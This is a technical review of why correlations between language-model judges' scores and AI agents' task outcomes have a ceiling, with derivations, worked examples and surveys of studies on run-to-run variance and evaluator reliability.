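# Limits on the correlation between evaluator scores and AI agents' outcomes

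## Why a correlation between scores and outcomes has a ceiling

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, reads what they return, edits files or records, and uses the results to choose its next step. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Every run has a transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and what it received in response, and an outcome, which is the result somebody wants, such as a working program. The transcript and the outcome can disagree. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tells the customer at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

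Checking outcomes directly can be slow or expensive, and sometimes it comes too late, as when a laboratory must decide which of fifty proposed experiments to fund. So developers use evaluators, which score an agent's work. A judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade the work, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A reward model is a network trained to output a number, usually on examples of better and worse work. Either kind may be given only the plan, before the agent has done anything. It may instead be given the transcript up to a certain step, which is useful when the score guides the agent's next move, or the whole transcript and the final state of the files or database.

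Researchers test an evaluator by scoring a few hundred runs and correlating the scores with the outcomes. This correlation has a ceiling below 1 because outcomes depend partly on events that happen after, or outside, what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator can't predict them. For example, a website may time out, random sampling may lead the model to take a different step, or another component in the pipeline may drop a file. Anthropic warns that an agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, with nothing changed in between. A correlation of 0.55 could therefore be far below the ceiling or close to it, so it isn't enough to show that the evaluator is mediocre.

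### Correlation, rank correlation and AUC

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line. When one of them is success or failure, coded 1 and 0, it is called the point-biserial correlation. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures only how consistently higher values of one quantity go with higher values of the other.

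AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The base rate is the share of runs that succeed.

### Deriving the ceiling

Let Y be the outcome and S the score. Let I stand for all the information that the evaluator has to go on: the text in front of it, plus anything it retains from training about tasks like this one. Now put together all the runs that would look identical to the evaluator. Within such a group the outcomes may still differ, and their average is E[Y | I], the expected outcome given the information. The ceiling is

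corr(S, Y) ≤ √( Var(E[Y | I]) / Var(Y) )

The highest possible correlation is the square root of the share of outcome variance that lies between groups of runs the evaluator can tell apart.

The proof is short, and it needs one assumption, about randomness in the score itself. A judge may give the same plan a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow; Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based graders. The argument tolerates this as long as the wobble is independent of Y given I. Among runs that look identical, in other words, a lucky high score must fall no more often on the ones that go on to succeed. Then S and Y do not covary within a group at all. Their whole covariance comes from differences between groups:

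Cov(S, Y) = Cov(S, E[Y | I])

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance of two quantities can never exceed the product of their standard deviations, so

Cov(S, E[Y | I]) ≤ sd(S) × sd(E[Y | I])

Dividing both sides by sd(S) × sd(Y) gives the correlation between score and outcome on the left. On the right, sd(S) cancels, leaving the ceiling, sd(E[Y | I]) / sd(Y). A score reaches this ceiling when it is an increasing linear function of E[Y | I], for example when the evaluator outputs the correct probability of success.

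Leave out the inequality and the same steps give an exact equation, which is perhaps the more useful result:

corr(S, Y) = corr(S, E[Y | I]) × √( Var(E[Y | I]) / Var(Y) )

The first factor measures how well the evaluator uses the information it has. The second factor is the ceiling, and improving the evaluator's judgement does not change it. A researcher who looks only at the product of the two cannot tell which factor is small.

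The assumption sometimes fails. If the agent revises its plan in response to the score, the score helps cause the outcome. If one outage disables both the agent's search tool and the judge's, the outage affects both the score and the outcome but isn't part of I. In such cases, the correlation can exceed the supposed ceiling.

Many agent benchmarks record only success or failure, and there the formula takes a simpler form. Write q for the probability of success given I, and p for the base rate. The outcome then has variance p(1 − p). Part of that is the variance of q from group to group. The rest is what remains inside the groups, which averages E[q(1 − q)]. The ceiling becomes

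√( 1 − E[q(1 − q)] / (p(1 − p)) )

The quantity q(1 − q) is zero when q is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when q is 0.5. At a given base rate, the ceiling is therefore lower when more of the runs have close to a 50% chance of success, given what the evaluator can see.

The same limit applies to Spearman correlations when the outcome is binary, because ranking the outcomes only relabels their two values, and the rank of a score is itself a score computed from the same information.

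### A plan judge, worked through

Suppose an agent writes a plan and then carries it out. Half of its plans are good. Chance also affects the outcome, so good plans succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. The base rate of success is therefore 0.45, and the variance of the outcome is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.

Now give the plans to a judge that never mistakes a good plan for a bad one. For this judge q is always either 0.8 or 0.1. The variance that remains is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 among runs with good plans and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 among runs with bad ones, 0.125 on average. The ceiling is the square root of 1 − 0.125/0.2475, which is 0.70. This judge is perfect at its job and its correlation with success is 0.70. No cleverer judge of the same plans could beat it, because nothing else in the plan bears on the result. (On the AUC scale the same judge gets 0.85. Of the successes, 89% began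 with a good plan; of the failures, 18% did.)

If the agent also depends on a tool that breaks in 30% of runs, regardless of the plan, and those runs all fail, good plans succeed 56% of the time, bad ones succeed 7% of the time, and the base rate drops to 0.315. The same calculation then gives a ceiling of 0.53, even though neither the plans nor the judge has changed. A team that measured a correlation of 0.70 in spring and 0.53 in autumn might well blame the judge's prompt for a drop caused by the tool.

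Suppose instead that the judge misclassifies 10% of plans, equally often in both directions. Its verdicts then correlate with true plan quality at 0.80. This is the first factor in the exact equation, and it multiplies the ceiling, so the correlation between verdicts and outcomes is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 with a sound tool and 0.80 × 0.53 = 0.42 with the flaky one.

A fallible judge in a stable environment has a correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.53 of a perfect judge in an unstable one. A few hundred runs would not be enough to distinguish the two statistically, but the team should improve the judge in the first case and repair the tool in the second.

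### The ceiling depends on what the evaluator sees

The ceiling of 0.53 applies to a judge that sees only the plan, not to the task itself. If the judge also sees the tool's error log, q is zero for the 30% of runs in which the tool broke and 0.8 or 0.1 for the others, as before. The ceiling then rises to 0.77 on the same runs. If the judge sees the final state of the database as well, every q is 0 or 1, so outcomes no longer vary within the groups and the ceiling is 1.

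Extra information never lowers the ceiling, because it can only split the groups more finely, which moves variance from within groups to between them. The scores of an evaluator that reads finished work should therefore correlate with outcomes far better than those of one that reads plans, so comparing their raw correlations gives little indication of which evaluator is better given the information it has.

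The ceiling also does not depend on the judge's skill. If a transcript contains everything needed to determine whether a program is correct, the ceiling is 1, even if the judge reading it can't work out the answer. The correlation between that judge's scores and the outcomes will then fall below the ceiling because of the judge's limited ability.

The ceiling also depends on the population of runs. Suppose the tool works and the agent gets better at planning, until nine plans in ten are good. Good and bad plans each succeed as often as before, and the judge still never errs, but the ceiling falls from 0.70 to 0.47. Most runs now have the same q, so there is less for the judge to distinguish, while accidents still affect the outcomes. The plan judge therefore appears worse as the agent improves. The ceiling needs recomputing whenever the available information or the population of runs changes.

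### Spearman's formula and repeated runs

The idea that noise lowers a correlation comes from Charles Spearman, the British psychologist for whom the rank correlation is named. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, traces classical test theory to a paper that Spearman published in 1904 as a graduate student. In it, Spearman split an observed score into a true score and an error, and used parallel tests to measure the error. The same paper discusses restriction of range, which occurred above when nearly all the plans were good. In a companion paper that year, Spearman applied the method to schoolchildren and adults, in what Revelle calls very small samples, and concluded that low correlations between simple mental tests and school performance reflected poor measurement more than a weak underlying relation.

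The method met resistance, and Spearman (1910) was still defending it six years later. He argued that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well two things were measured as on the things themselves.

His formula rests on the notion of reliability, the share of a measure's variance that repeats when somebody repeats the measurement. In the modern notation of *A standard for test reliability in group research*, it reads

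ρ(X, Y) = ρ(true X, true Y) × √( reliability of X × reliability of Y )

The observed correlation is the correlation between the true values, weakened by noise in both measures. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of gene activity in yeast, derives this result. Errors that are independent of everything else cancel out of the covariance, on average, but add to the variances, so the correlation's numerator stays the same while its denominator grows. The derivation also shows that reliability can be estimated by measuring the same thing twice and correlating the two readings.

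Most textbook examples put the error in the test. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, notes that a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40 cannot have a correlation above √0.40, about 0.63, with anything, even when the thing it predicts contains no error. With agents, the larger error may be in the outcome, but the limit is calculated the same way. In the plan example, the true part of the outcome is the plan's probability of success, and the error is the variation due to chance. The reliability of a single run's outcome is 0.1225/0.2475, or 0.495, and its square root is again about 0.70.

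For outcomes of repeated runs the usual name for this share is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the part of the variance that lies between groups and not between repeats within a group. Here a group is a plan. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, write out the version for an average of k measurements. Their measurements are ratings by different people, about 17 for each phrase and gender category, and they use the result to mark how well any language model could match the average rater. In their model each rating is a true value plus independent noise, and

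ICC of the mean of k = variance between items / (variance between items + noise variance / k)

Averaging the outcomes of k runs of each plan divides the noise variance by k without changing the true differences between plans. If the agent carries out each plan five times and researchers record the share of successes, the noise variance falls from 0.125 to 0.025, the ICC rises from 0.495 to 0.83, and the ceiling on a perfect judge's correlation with outcomes rises from 0.70 to about 0.91.

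The Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the same answer without a variance table. If one measurement has reliability R, the mean of k of them has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.495 and k = 5, this is again 0.83. The values for all variants of the example are below, assuming the flaky tool breaks independently in each run.

| What the judge sees, and what its score predicts | Sound tool | Flaky tool |
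|---|---|---|
| The plan, no mistakes; one run | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| The plan, 10% of plans misjudged; one run | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| The plan, no mistakes; mean of five runs | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The plan, 10% of plans misjudged; mean of five runs | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| The plan and the tool's error log, no mistakes; one run | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| The final state, no mistakes; one run | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the number of runs per plan grows, the perfect judge's correlation approaches 1 and the fallible judge's approaches 0.80, its correlation with true plan quality. Repetition reduces the noise in the outcome toward zero, so only the evaluator's own error keeps the correlation below 1.

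In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied which mathematics problems a language model would get better at after further training, comparing separate training runs by different groups on the same starting model. For one starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the component common to all the runs made up 0.36 of the variance in a single run's gains. A predictor that matched this common component exactly would therefore have a correlation of √0.36, or 0.60, with a single run's gains. For the average of eight runs, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.82, which has a square root of 0.90. This matches the ceiling Duan reports for the average of the eight independent runs, which was calculated differently, by splitting the runs into halves, correlating the halves, and using Spearman–Brown to adjust the result to all eight runs.

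Grouping runs by score also averages their outcomes. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service-style agents, sorts runs by the judge's score from 1 to 7 and correlates the score with the success rate in each of the seven bins. The Spearman correlations are 0.86 on one set of runs and 0.96 on another. Averaging within bins removes most of the run-to-run noise, so these correlations don't show that the judge predicts single runs nearly as well.

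The correlation between two repeated runs is lower than the ceiling, though the two are commonly confused. In the example, two runs from the same plan correlate at 0.495, while a perfect judge's scores correlate with outcomes at 0.70. A second run is a worse predictor than a perfect judge because it has noise of its own. Wan and colleagues make a similar distinction for human raters, separating how well a typical rater agrees with the average of the others from the stricter limit that applies to an ideal predictor. They add that a measured correlation can exceed either limit by chance when there are few data.

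Repeating the wrong part of a run can also give the wrong ceiling. The figure of 0.495 comes from carrying out the same plan again. Researchers more often restart the agent from the beginning, with the same task and configuration (the model, prompt, tools, surrounding software and budget). The agent then writes a new plan each time, so differences in plan quality count as noise. If every task in the benchmark were like the one in the example, with a good plan half the time, full restarts on the same task would agree no better than runs on different tasks. The ICC would be zero, but the plan judge would still reach a correlation of 0.70. An ICC over tasks and configurations limits an evaluator that uses only the task and the configuration, and an evaluator that also uses information from the particular run can exceed that limit.

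Spearman's argument assumes that errors are independent across repeats. An error that recurs in every repeat is counted as signal, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. Duan originally measured each gain against a single estimate of the starting model's ability, so any error in that estimate affected all the gains equally. With separately estimated baselines, the ceilings fell from 0.89 to 0.80 for one starting model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the other.

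### Three causes of a low correlation

The correlation between scores and outcomes can be low because the outcomes are noisy, because the outcome labels contain errors, or because the evaluator measures the wrong thing. These causes can occur together.

Outcome noise comes from chance events during a run, such as a flaky tool or an unlucky step. The recorded outcome is accurate, but the run could easily have gone the other way. The ceiling formula describes how this noise limits the correlation. When this noise is present, the correlation rises as researchers average over repeated runs.

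The outcome label can itself be wrong. Anthropic's guide reports that one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.5, was marked as failing a flight-booking test after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen. The guide also describes a defect found in an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench. A task may ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path, so an agent can fail even when its script is correct.

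Errors in the outcome labels limit the correlation even for an evaluator that sees everything. Suppose a judge reads the final state and is always right about success, but 10% of successes are labeled failures and 10% of failures are labeled successes. At a base rate of 0.45, the judge's correlation with the labels is about 0.80. Running the agent again may not expose the problem, because a faulty check tends to reject the same good solution every time. The labels then agree across runs, so their measured reliability is high and the calculated ceiling is close to 1. An evaluator that shared the check's mistake would correlate better with the labels than the accurate judge.

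An evaluator can also be consistent and attentive and still measure something other than success. *GAUGE* deliberately degraded an agent by capping the number of steps it could take, so that every run broke off in the middle of the task. The verified success rate was 0.00, but a panel of human raters gave these conversations an average satisfaction of 4.64 out of 7, higher than the 4.15 they gave the standard configuration, which succeeded 67% of the time. The capped agent seemed helpful turn by turn. Language-model judges also scored the degraded agents in the middle of the scale. More repetitions would not have corrected these scores, because the agent failed every time, so its outcomes had no run-to-run noise to remove.

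High reliability doesn't guarantee a high correlation with outcomes. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time but little information about the water's temperature. The same applies to the judge that misclassifies 10% of plans. If its errors are independent on each reading, two readings of the same plan correlate at 0.64, and averaging several readings will improve the score. If it accepts the same flawed plans every time, the two readings agree perfectly and its measured reliability is 1, but its correlation with success is still 0.56.

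Fairly modest measurements can rule out some of these explanations. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a judge's rubric scores for 100 reasoning transcripts correlated at 0.62 with whether the final answer was correct. When the same judge scored 10 fixed transcripts 10 times each, its verdicts on the rubric items agreed 98.3% of the time, so randomness in the judge explains very little of the gap between 0.62 and 1. Chance in the outcome should also explain little, because a transcript of this kind ordinarily contains the answer, and whether that answer is correct does not change. Apart from label errors, the remaining explanation is that the rubric rewards sound steps, which only partly overlap with right answers. Incorrect transcripts still satisfied about a quarter of the recommended items, and correct ones missed about a quarter.

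Duan points out that a weak predictor cannot be distinguished from an unpredictable target without measuring the ceiling. In that study, the best signal available before training correlated at 0.52 with the average gains for one of the two starting models. The ceiling on those problems was 0.95, so the gains were predictable, but the signal captured only about 30% (0.52²/0.95²) of the variance that a perfect predictor could have explained.

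The traditional way to make this separation is to reverse Spearman's formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, says one merit of this correction is that it shows whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated. The estimate can be far off when reliabilities are low. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. The correction also removes only error that varies between repeats. If a test suite rejects the same valid solution in every run, that error doesn't lower the reliability, so the correction doesn't remove it and the evaluator appears worse than it is.

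## How much an agent's results vary when nothing is changed

The plan judge's ceiling of 0.70 was calculated from made-up success rates. To measure real ones, researchers repeat the same task with the agent's configuration fixed, then compare how much results vary among repeats with how much they vary between tasks or configurations. The studies below publish intraclass correlations (ICCs) or counts of successes. The ceilings are calculated from those figures by taking the square root of the ICC.

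### Four scientific tasks, 432 configurations

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on four tasks, each with a published specialist model that the agent could find and operate. The tasks were estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA that switch genes on) and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied how much information the agent had about the specialist model, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly they prompted it to check its work, its time limit, and which of three Qwen language models it used. They ran each of the 432 configurations per task five times, for 8,640 runs in all.

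On three of the tasks, the specialist beats the language model working alone, and the score for those tasks is the share of the gap that the agent closes. The specialist is weaker on the astronomy questions, so this measure doesn't apply to them.

The researchers first checked whether each run had made a genuine attempt, meaning that its result beat a trivial answer by a set margin. Using only the genuine attempts, they then divided the variance in scores into a part between configurations and a part between repeats. Variance squares every deviation, so without the first step a few disastrous runs, such as those that load the wrong specialist, would outweigh the ordinary differences. The first step also excludes trivial answers that score well on the gap measure. On the redshift task, the language model alone does so badly that guessing the average redshift for every galaxy would close 78%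 of the gap.

Among genuine attempts on the three tasks, differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 54% or so. Including failed attempts lowered the share between configurations to 39.4%. A predictor based only on the configuration could therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.68 with the scores of genuine attempts and 0.63 with those of all completed runs.

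Wiedmann and colleagues subtracted each task's average score before pooling the tasks. Otherwise, differences between tasks, such as galaxies and RNA, would have counted as differences between configurations, and the pooled ICC would have been higher than the ICC of any single task. A predictor could then have reached a high correlation just by identifying the task.

| Task | Completed runs without a genuine attempt | ICC, all completed runs | ICC, genuine attempts | Ceiling, all completed runs | Ceiling, genuine attempts |
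|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 53.8% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Astronomy questions | 4.7% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Promoters | 0.5% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| RNA folding | 8.7% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Three tasks pooled, task averages removed | 20.6% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Dropping the failed attempts doesn't always raise the ICC. On RNA folding it lowers the ICC, probably because some configurations predictably fail more often than others. On the astronomy questions, almost no predictable variation remains. Nearly every run (99.8%) used the weaker specialist, and average accuracy stayed close to the specialist's, so knowing the configuration helps little. Results on these questions were not especially variable. Relative to the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist's, repeated runs varied about five times as much on the redshift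 task as on the astronomy questions.

The 54% also averages over very different configurations. On the redshift task, when the agent had a full recipe, every completed run reproduced the specialist's score exactly. When the agent had no information about the specialist, around nine in ten completed runs made no genuine attempt.

Selecting runs by their results can bias the variance estimate, so the researchers report both versions. Also, 19.3% of all runs ran out of time and have no score. On RNA folding, 72% of configurations finished in some repeats but not in others, and the ICC does not include that noise.

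### Sixty-four attempts at each question

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues measured how much each agent's results varied between attempts at the same question. They used 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose answers draw on several documents, and all 165 validation questions from GAIA, which has three levels that require progressively more steps and tools. Most agents tried each question 64 times.

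In the summary, ICCs range from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, although the detailed FRAMES results include one agent at 0.735. For a predictor that knows only the question and the agent, the maximum correlation is about 0.70 to 0.84 on FRAMES and 0.55 to 0.88 on GAIA. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging eight runs raises the lowest ICC from 0.304 to 0.78, and the corresponding maximum correlation from 0.55 to about 0.88.

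The last three columns below are calculated from the published variances. The disagreement rate is the chance that two runs on the same question end differently, and it equals twice the variance within questions.

| Agent (with web search) and benchmark | Success rate | ICC | Two runs disagree | Ceiling, one run | Ceiling, mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% | 0.55 | 0.88 |
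| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% | 0.70 | 0.94 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's repeated runs disagree twice as often as GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent, because they treat a low ICC as a sign of an inconsistent agent. GPT-4o fails nearly all of those questions nearly every time, so its runs seldom disagree. Its ICC is low because its success rate hardly varies from question to question, which leaves little variation for a predictor to capture. GPT-5 succeeds much more often on some questions than on others, and that raises its ICC.

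On FRAMES, repeated runs on the same question disagree somewhat more often with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. The variance between questions changes more, halving from 0.174 with GPT-4o to 0.088 with GPT-5 as more questions become easy.

Some of the measured noise also has little to do with the agents' answers. A language model graded the answers, but its consistency was not checked, and attempts that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. With few runs per question, the results would also have looked more consistent than they were. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimated ICC was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64, because the formula counts noise left in each question's average as a difference between questions.

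### Repeated runs on coding benchmarks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The runs used three models and two scaffolds (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions). An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

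Those are averages over 500 tasks, in which most of the reversals on single tasks cancel out. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some repeats and failed in others.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), one model, when run twice, succeeded in one run and failed in the other on 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks. A second model did so on 12.7% of 820 tasks.

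In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, never on 28, and sometimes on the other 45. These counts imply an ICC between about 0.72 and 0.77 and a disagreement rate of 10% to 12%, close to the *WatchPoint* figures. A predictor that knows how hard each task is for this agent could therefore reach a correlation with outcomes of at most 0.85 to 0.88. This limit is higher than in the scientific tasks largely because differences between tasks count here. Such a predictor could not help choose among several attempts at the same task.

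### Replies from the environment

Run-to-run noise can come from the environment, from the model's random choices or from other components of the pipeline.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closest to isolating the first of these. They reran the commands from recorded runs in a fresh container with no network access, checking after every step that the output and changed files matched the record. Of 94 runs, 70 replayed exactly. The other 24 printed values that changed between executions. The researchers then restarted the agent from saved points in 47 failed runs, using new random seeds, about 331 times per run. Because the starting state was the same each time and the replayed steps had behaved identically, differences between continuations came mainly from the model's sampling. The tests added no visible noise, since no verdict changed when the researchers reran them on 46 patches.

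This shows how much an agent can vary in a stable environment, but the researchers had discarded the runs that didn't replay. A run can also fail to replay and still reach the same outcome. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines ways of reconstructing archived runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. Under a strict comparison, the choice of method mattered in 26 cases. When the comparison was between final databases and test verdicts, four discrepancies remained and one further case was unmeasured.

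*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately added environment noise during training by replacing some of the replayed tool outputs with outputs from other reruns. The trained agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 36.2% with no replacements, 35.6% with 5% replaced and 34.8% with 10%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point could be chance. The experiment also measures how much the noise harms training, rather than how much an agent's outcomes vary.

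The split between environment noise and sampling noise is unmeasured for agents that use live websites and services. Mustahsan and colleagues list slow responses, rate limits and unstable services among the causes of variation, but their ICC doesn't separate these from the agent's own choices. Measuring the split would require running the same agent against both a live environment and a recorded one, which none of these studies did. Researchers could also hold the sampling fixed and vary the environment, but this isn't always possible. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of restarts with OpenAI's Codex agent, notes that researchers can't set the software's sampling seed.

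### Random choices by the agent

Sampling matters most when success depends on a discovery that the agent makes in only some runs. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. GPT-4o had to download every page of a table from a mock data service and remove the duplicates, and it scored either 0 or 1. In 30 further runs it succeeded 14 times. It changed a mistaken request for page 0 in all 14 successes and in none of the 16 failures.

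In the redshift task, most of the noise probably also came from the agent's search for a method. The recipe removed all variation in scores among completed runs, even though it changed neither the tools nor the random sampling.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token, doesn't eliminate the variation. At that setting, Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points, and the *WatchPoint* flips occurred too. Small numerical differences on the model's servers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that the SWE-bench runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

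### Other parts of the pipeline

When the outcome is a judge's score, noise can enter after the agent has finished. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, describes a pipeline in which a model writes a web page, a program clicks through it in a browser, and a judge scores what happened. The team repeated different parts of this process five times on a benchmark of 300 tasks and measured how much the Elo ratings varied, on a scale where the median model has 1500 points.

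| Stages repeated | Claude Opus 4.7, standard deviation | Qwen3.7-Max checkpoint, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Rendering and judging | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| Generation, rendering and judging | 10.4 | 2.8 |

These estimates are too rough to divide the variance among the stages, although the team concludes that generation is the main source of noise for Claude and judging for Qwen. Each row repeats everything in the row above plus one more stage, so the numbers should rise down each column if the stages add independent noise. They don't, and for Qwen the full process varies about a quarter as much as judging alone. The estimates do show that judging the same recordings again can move a rating by around 10 points, when the two models are about 40 points apart.

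The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, also adds non-negligible noise. Three complete reruns gave success rates with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points for two agents, and judging fixed transcripts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Judge noise appears to matter less in *AgentLens*, where 60.5% of the variance in the quality index came from whether the agent reached a formally verified final state, and judge scores accounted for a smaller share.

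The scaffold can change results too. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with a simulated user, with each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance in rewards and the choice of model for 0.8%. But each model tried each task only once per scaffold, and the researchers say single-trial noise was about as large as the differences, so this is weak evidence even that the scaffold mattered more than the model.

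Changing the scaffold changes the agent's configuration, so the resulting differences are not run-to-run noise. They act like noise, though, when researchers pool runs from several scaffolds and the evaluator can't tell which scaffold produced a given plan. In an extreme case from Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, seven models submitted identical data through a scaffold that handled retries, paging and duplicates by itself. When the models had to do that work themselves, their accuracy on the same task ranged from 0 to 1.

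### Reading the transcript removes much of this limit

An evaluator that reads the transcript can exceed the limits these ICCs imply, because the transcript shows many of the differences between repeats, including error messages from the environment. In the page-0 example, a predictor given only the task and the model cannot distinguish the 14 successes from the 16 failures, so its maximum correlation with the outcome within that task is zero. An evaluator that checks whether the agent changed the request would have a correlation of 1 with the outcome in those 30 runs.

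Shen and colleagues used restarts to measure how an agent's chance of success changes during a run. The chance starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at 0 or 1. In all 47 failed runs, they found a point from which the chance of recovery had a 95% upper bound below 15%. A judge that recognized such points could predict these failures with little uncertainty, even on tasks where the agent succeeds about half the time.

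Judges may not recognize the steps that most reduce an agent's chance of success. Researchers asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step at which the chance of success fell most. Two of the four also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. These results don't measure how well judges' scores correlate with outcomes, because finding the first mistake is a different task from predicting success. Seeing the whole transcript greatly raises the correlation a judge could reach, but the results suggest that judges may fall well short of it.

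If a second judge produces the outcome by scoring the finished work, even a perfect reader of the transcript could not predict the random variation in that judge's scores, because it arises after the transcript ends. Only averaging several judgments of the same work will reduce it.

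## Rubric scores and exact answers in long biology tasks

When a fixed program checks an agent's final answer, the same answer always gets the same verdict, so an evaluator that reads the whole transcript could in principle predict every outcome. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) graded more than a thousand long biology runs this way and had four language-model judges score the transcripts. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.90, but their scores correlated with passing at only 0.29.

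### Two ways of grading a run

scBench-Long comes from the company LatchBio. It has 21 tasks on single-cell data, which are measurements of gene activity and other molecular features in individual cells. The data come from five published studies, on subjects ranging from melanoma to embryos that contain both human and monkey cells. The agent receives raw or nearly raw data, some experimental context and a short question, but no instructions on method.

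Diks and colleagues took candidate conclusions from the original papers and kept a task only if they could reproduce the conclusion from the data the agent would have. They also added wrong answers that common shortcuts would produce, and read transcripts from several model families to look for flaws in the tasks.

The agent fills in a structured answer using a fixed vocabulary that includes cell states, gene regulators and directions of change. A program compares this with the accepted answer, allowing for listed synonyms and failing some biologically incompatible answers outright. The agent can use any method, but a run passes only if the whole answer is right.

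The researchers tested 17 configurations, each a model paired with a harness (also called a scaffold), usually three times per task. Only 125 of the 1,068 completed runs (11.7%) passed. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 25.4% of its runs. Five of the tasks had no passing runs.

The task writers also created a rubric for each task, because a failure alone doesn't show how far the agent got. The rubrics list "chokepoints", decisions that should matter on any sensible route to the answer. Examples include choosing the right comparison, keeping track of which donor each cell came from, and checking whether a claim based on RNA also fits the data on which stretches of DNA are open to regulation. Each judge scored the transcript as a fraction of the available points, and the researchers averaged the scores. They use these averages to diagnose failures, while the pass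 rate remains the benchmark's official score.

### How the base rate affects the correlation

The AUC for the same scores was 0.77, which looks much better than the Pearson correlation of 0.29. Much of the difference comes from the low pass rate. When passes are rare, even high-scoring runs often fail, which lowers the correlation but doesn't affect AUC, because AUC compares one pass with one failure at a time.

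The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the scores of passing and failing runs follow two normal curves with the same standard deviation. Let d be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It follows from the AUC:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. At a base rate of p, the outcome has variance p(1 − p), the scores have variance 1 + d²p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two is d × p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

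r = d√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + d²p(1 − p))

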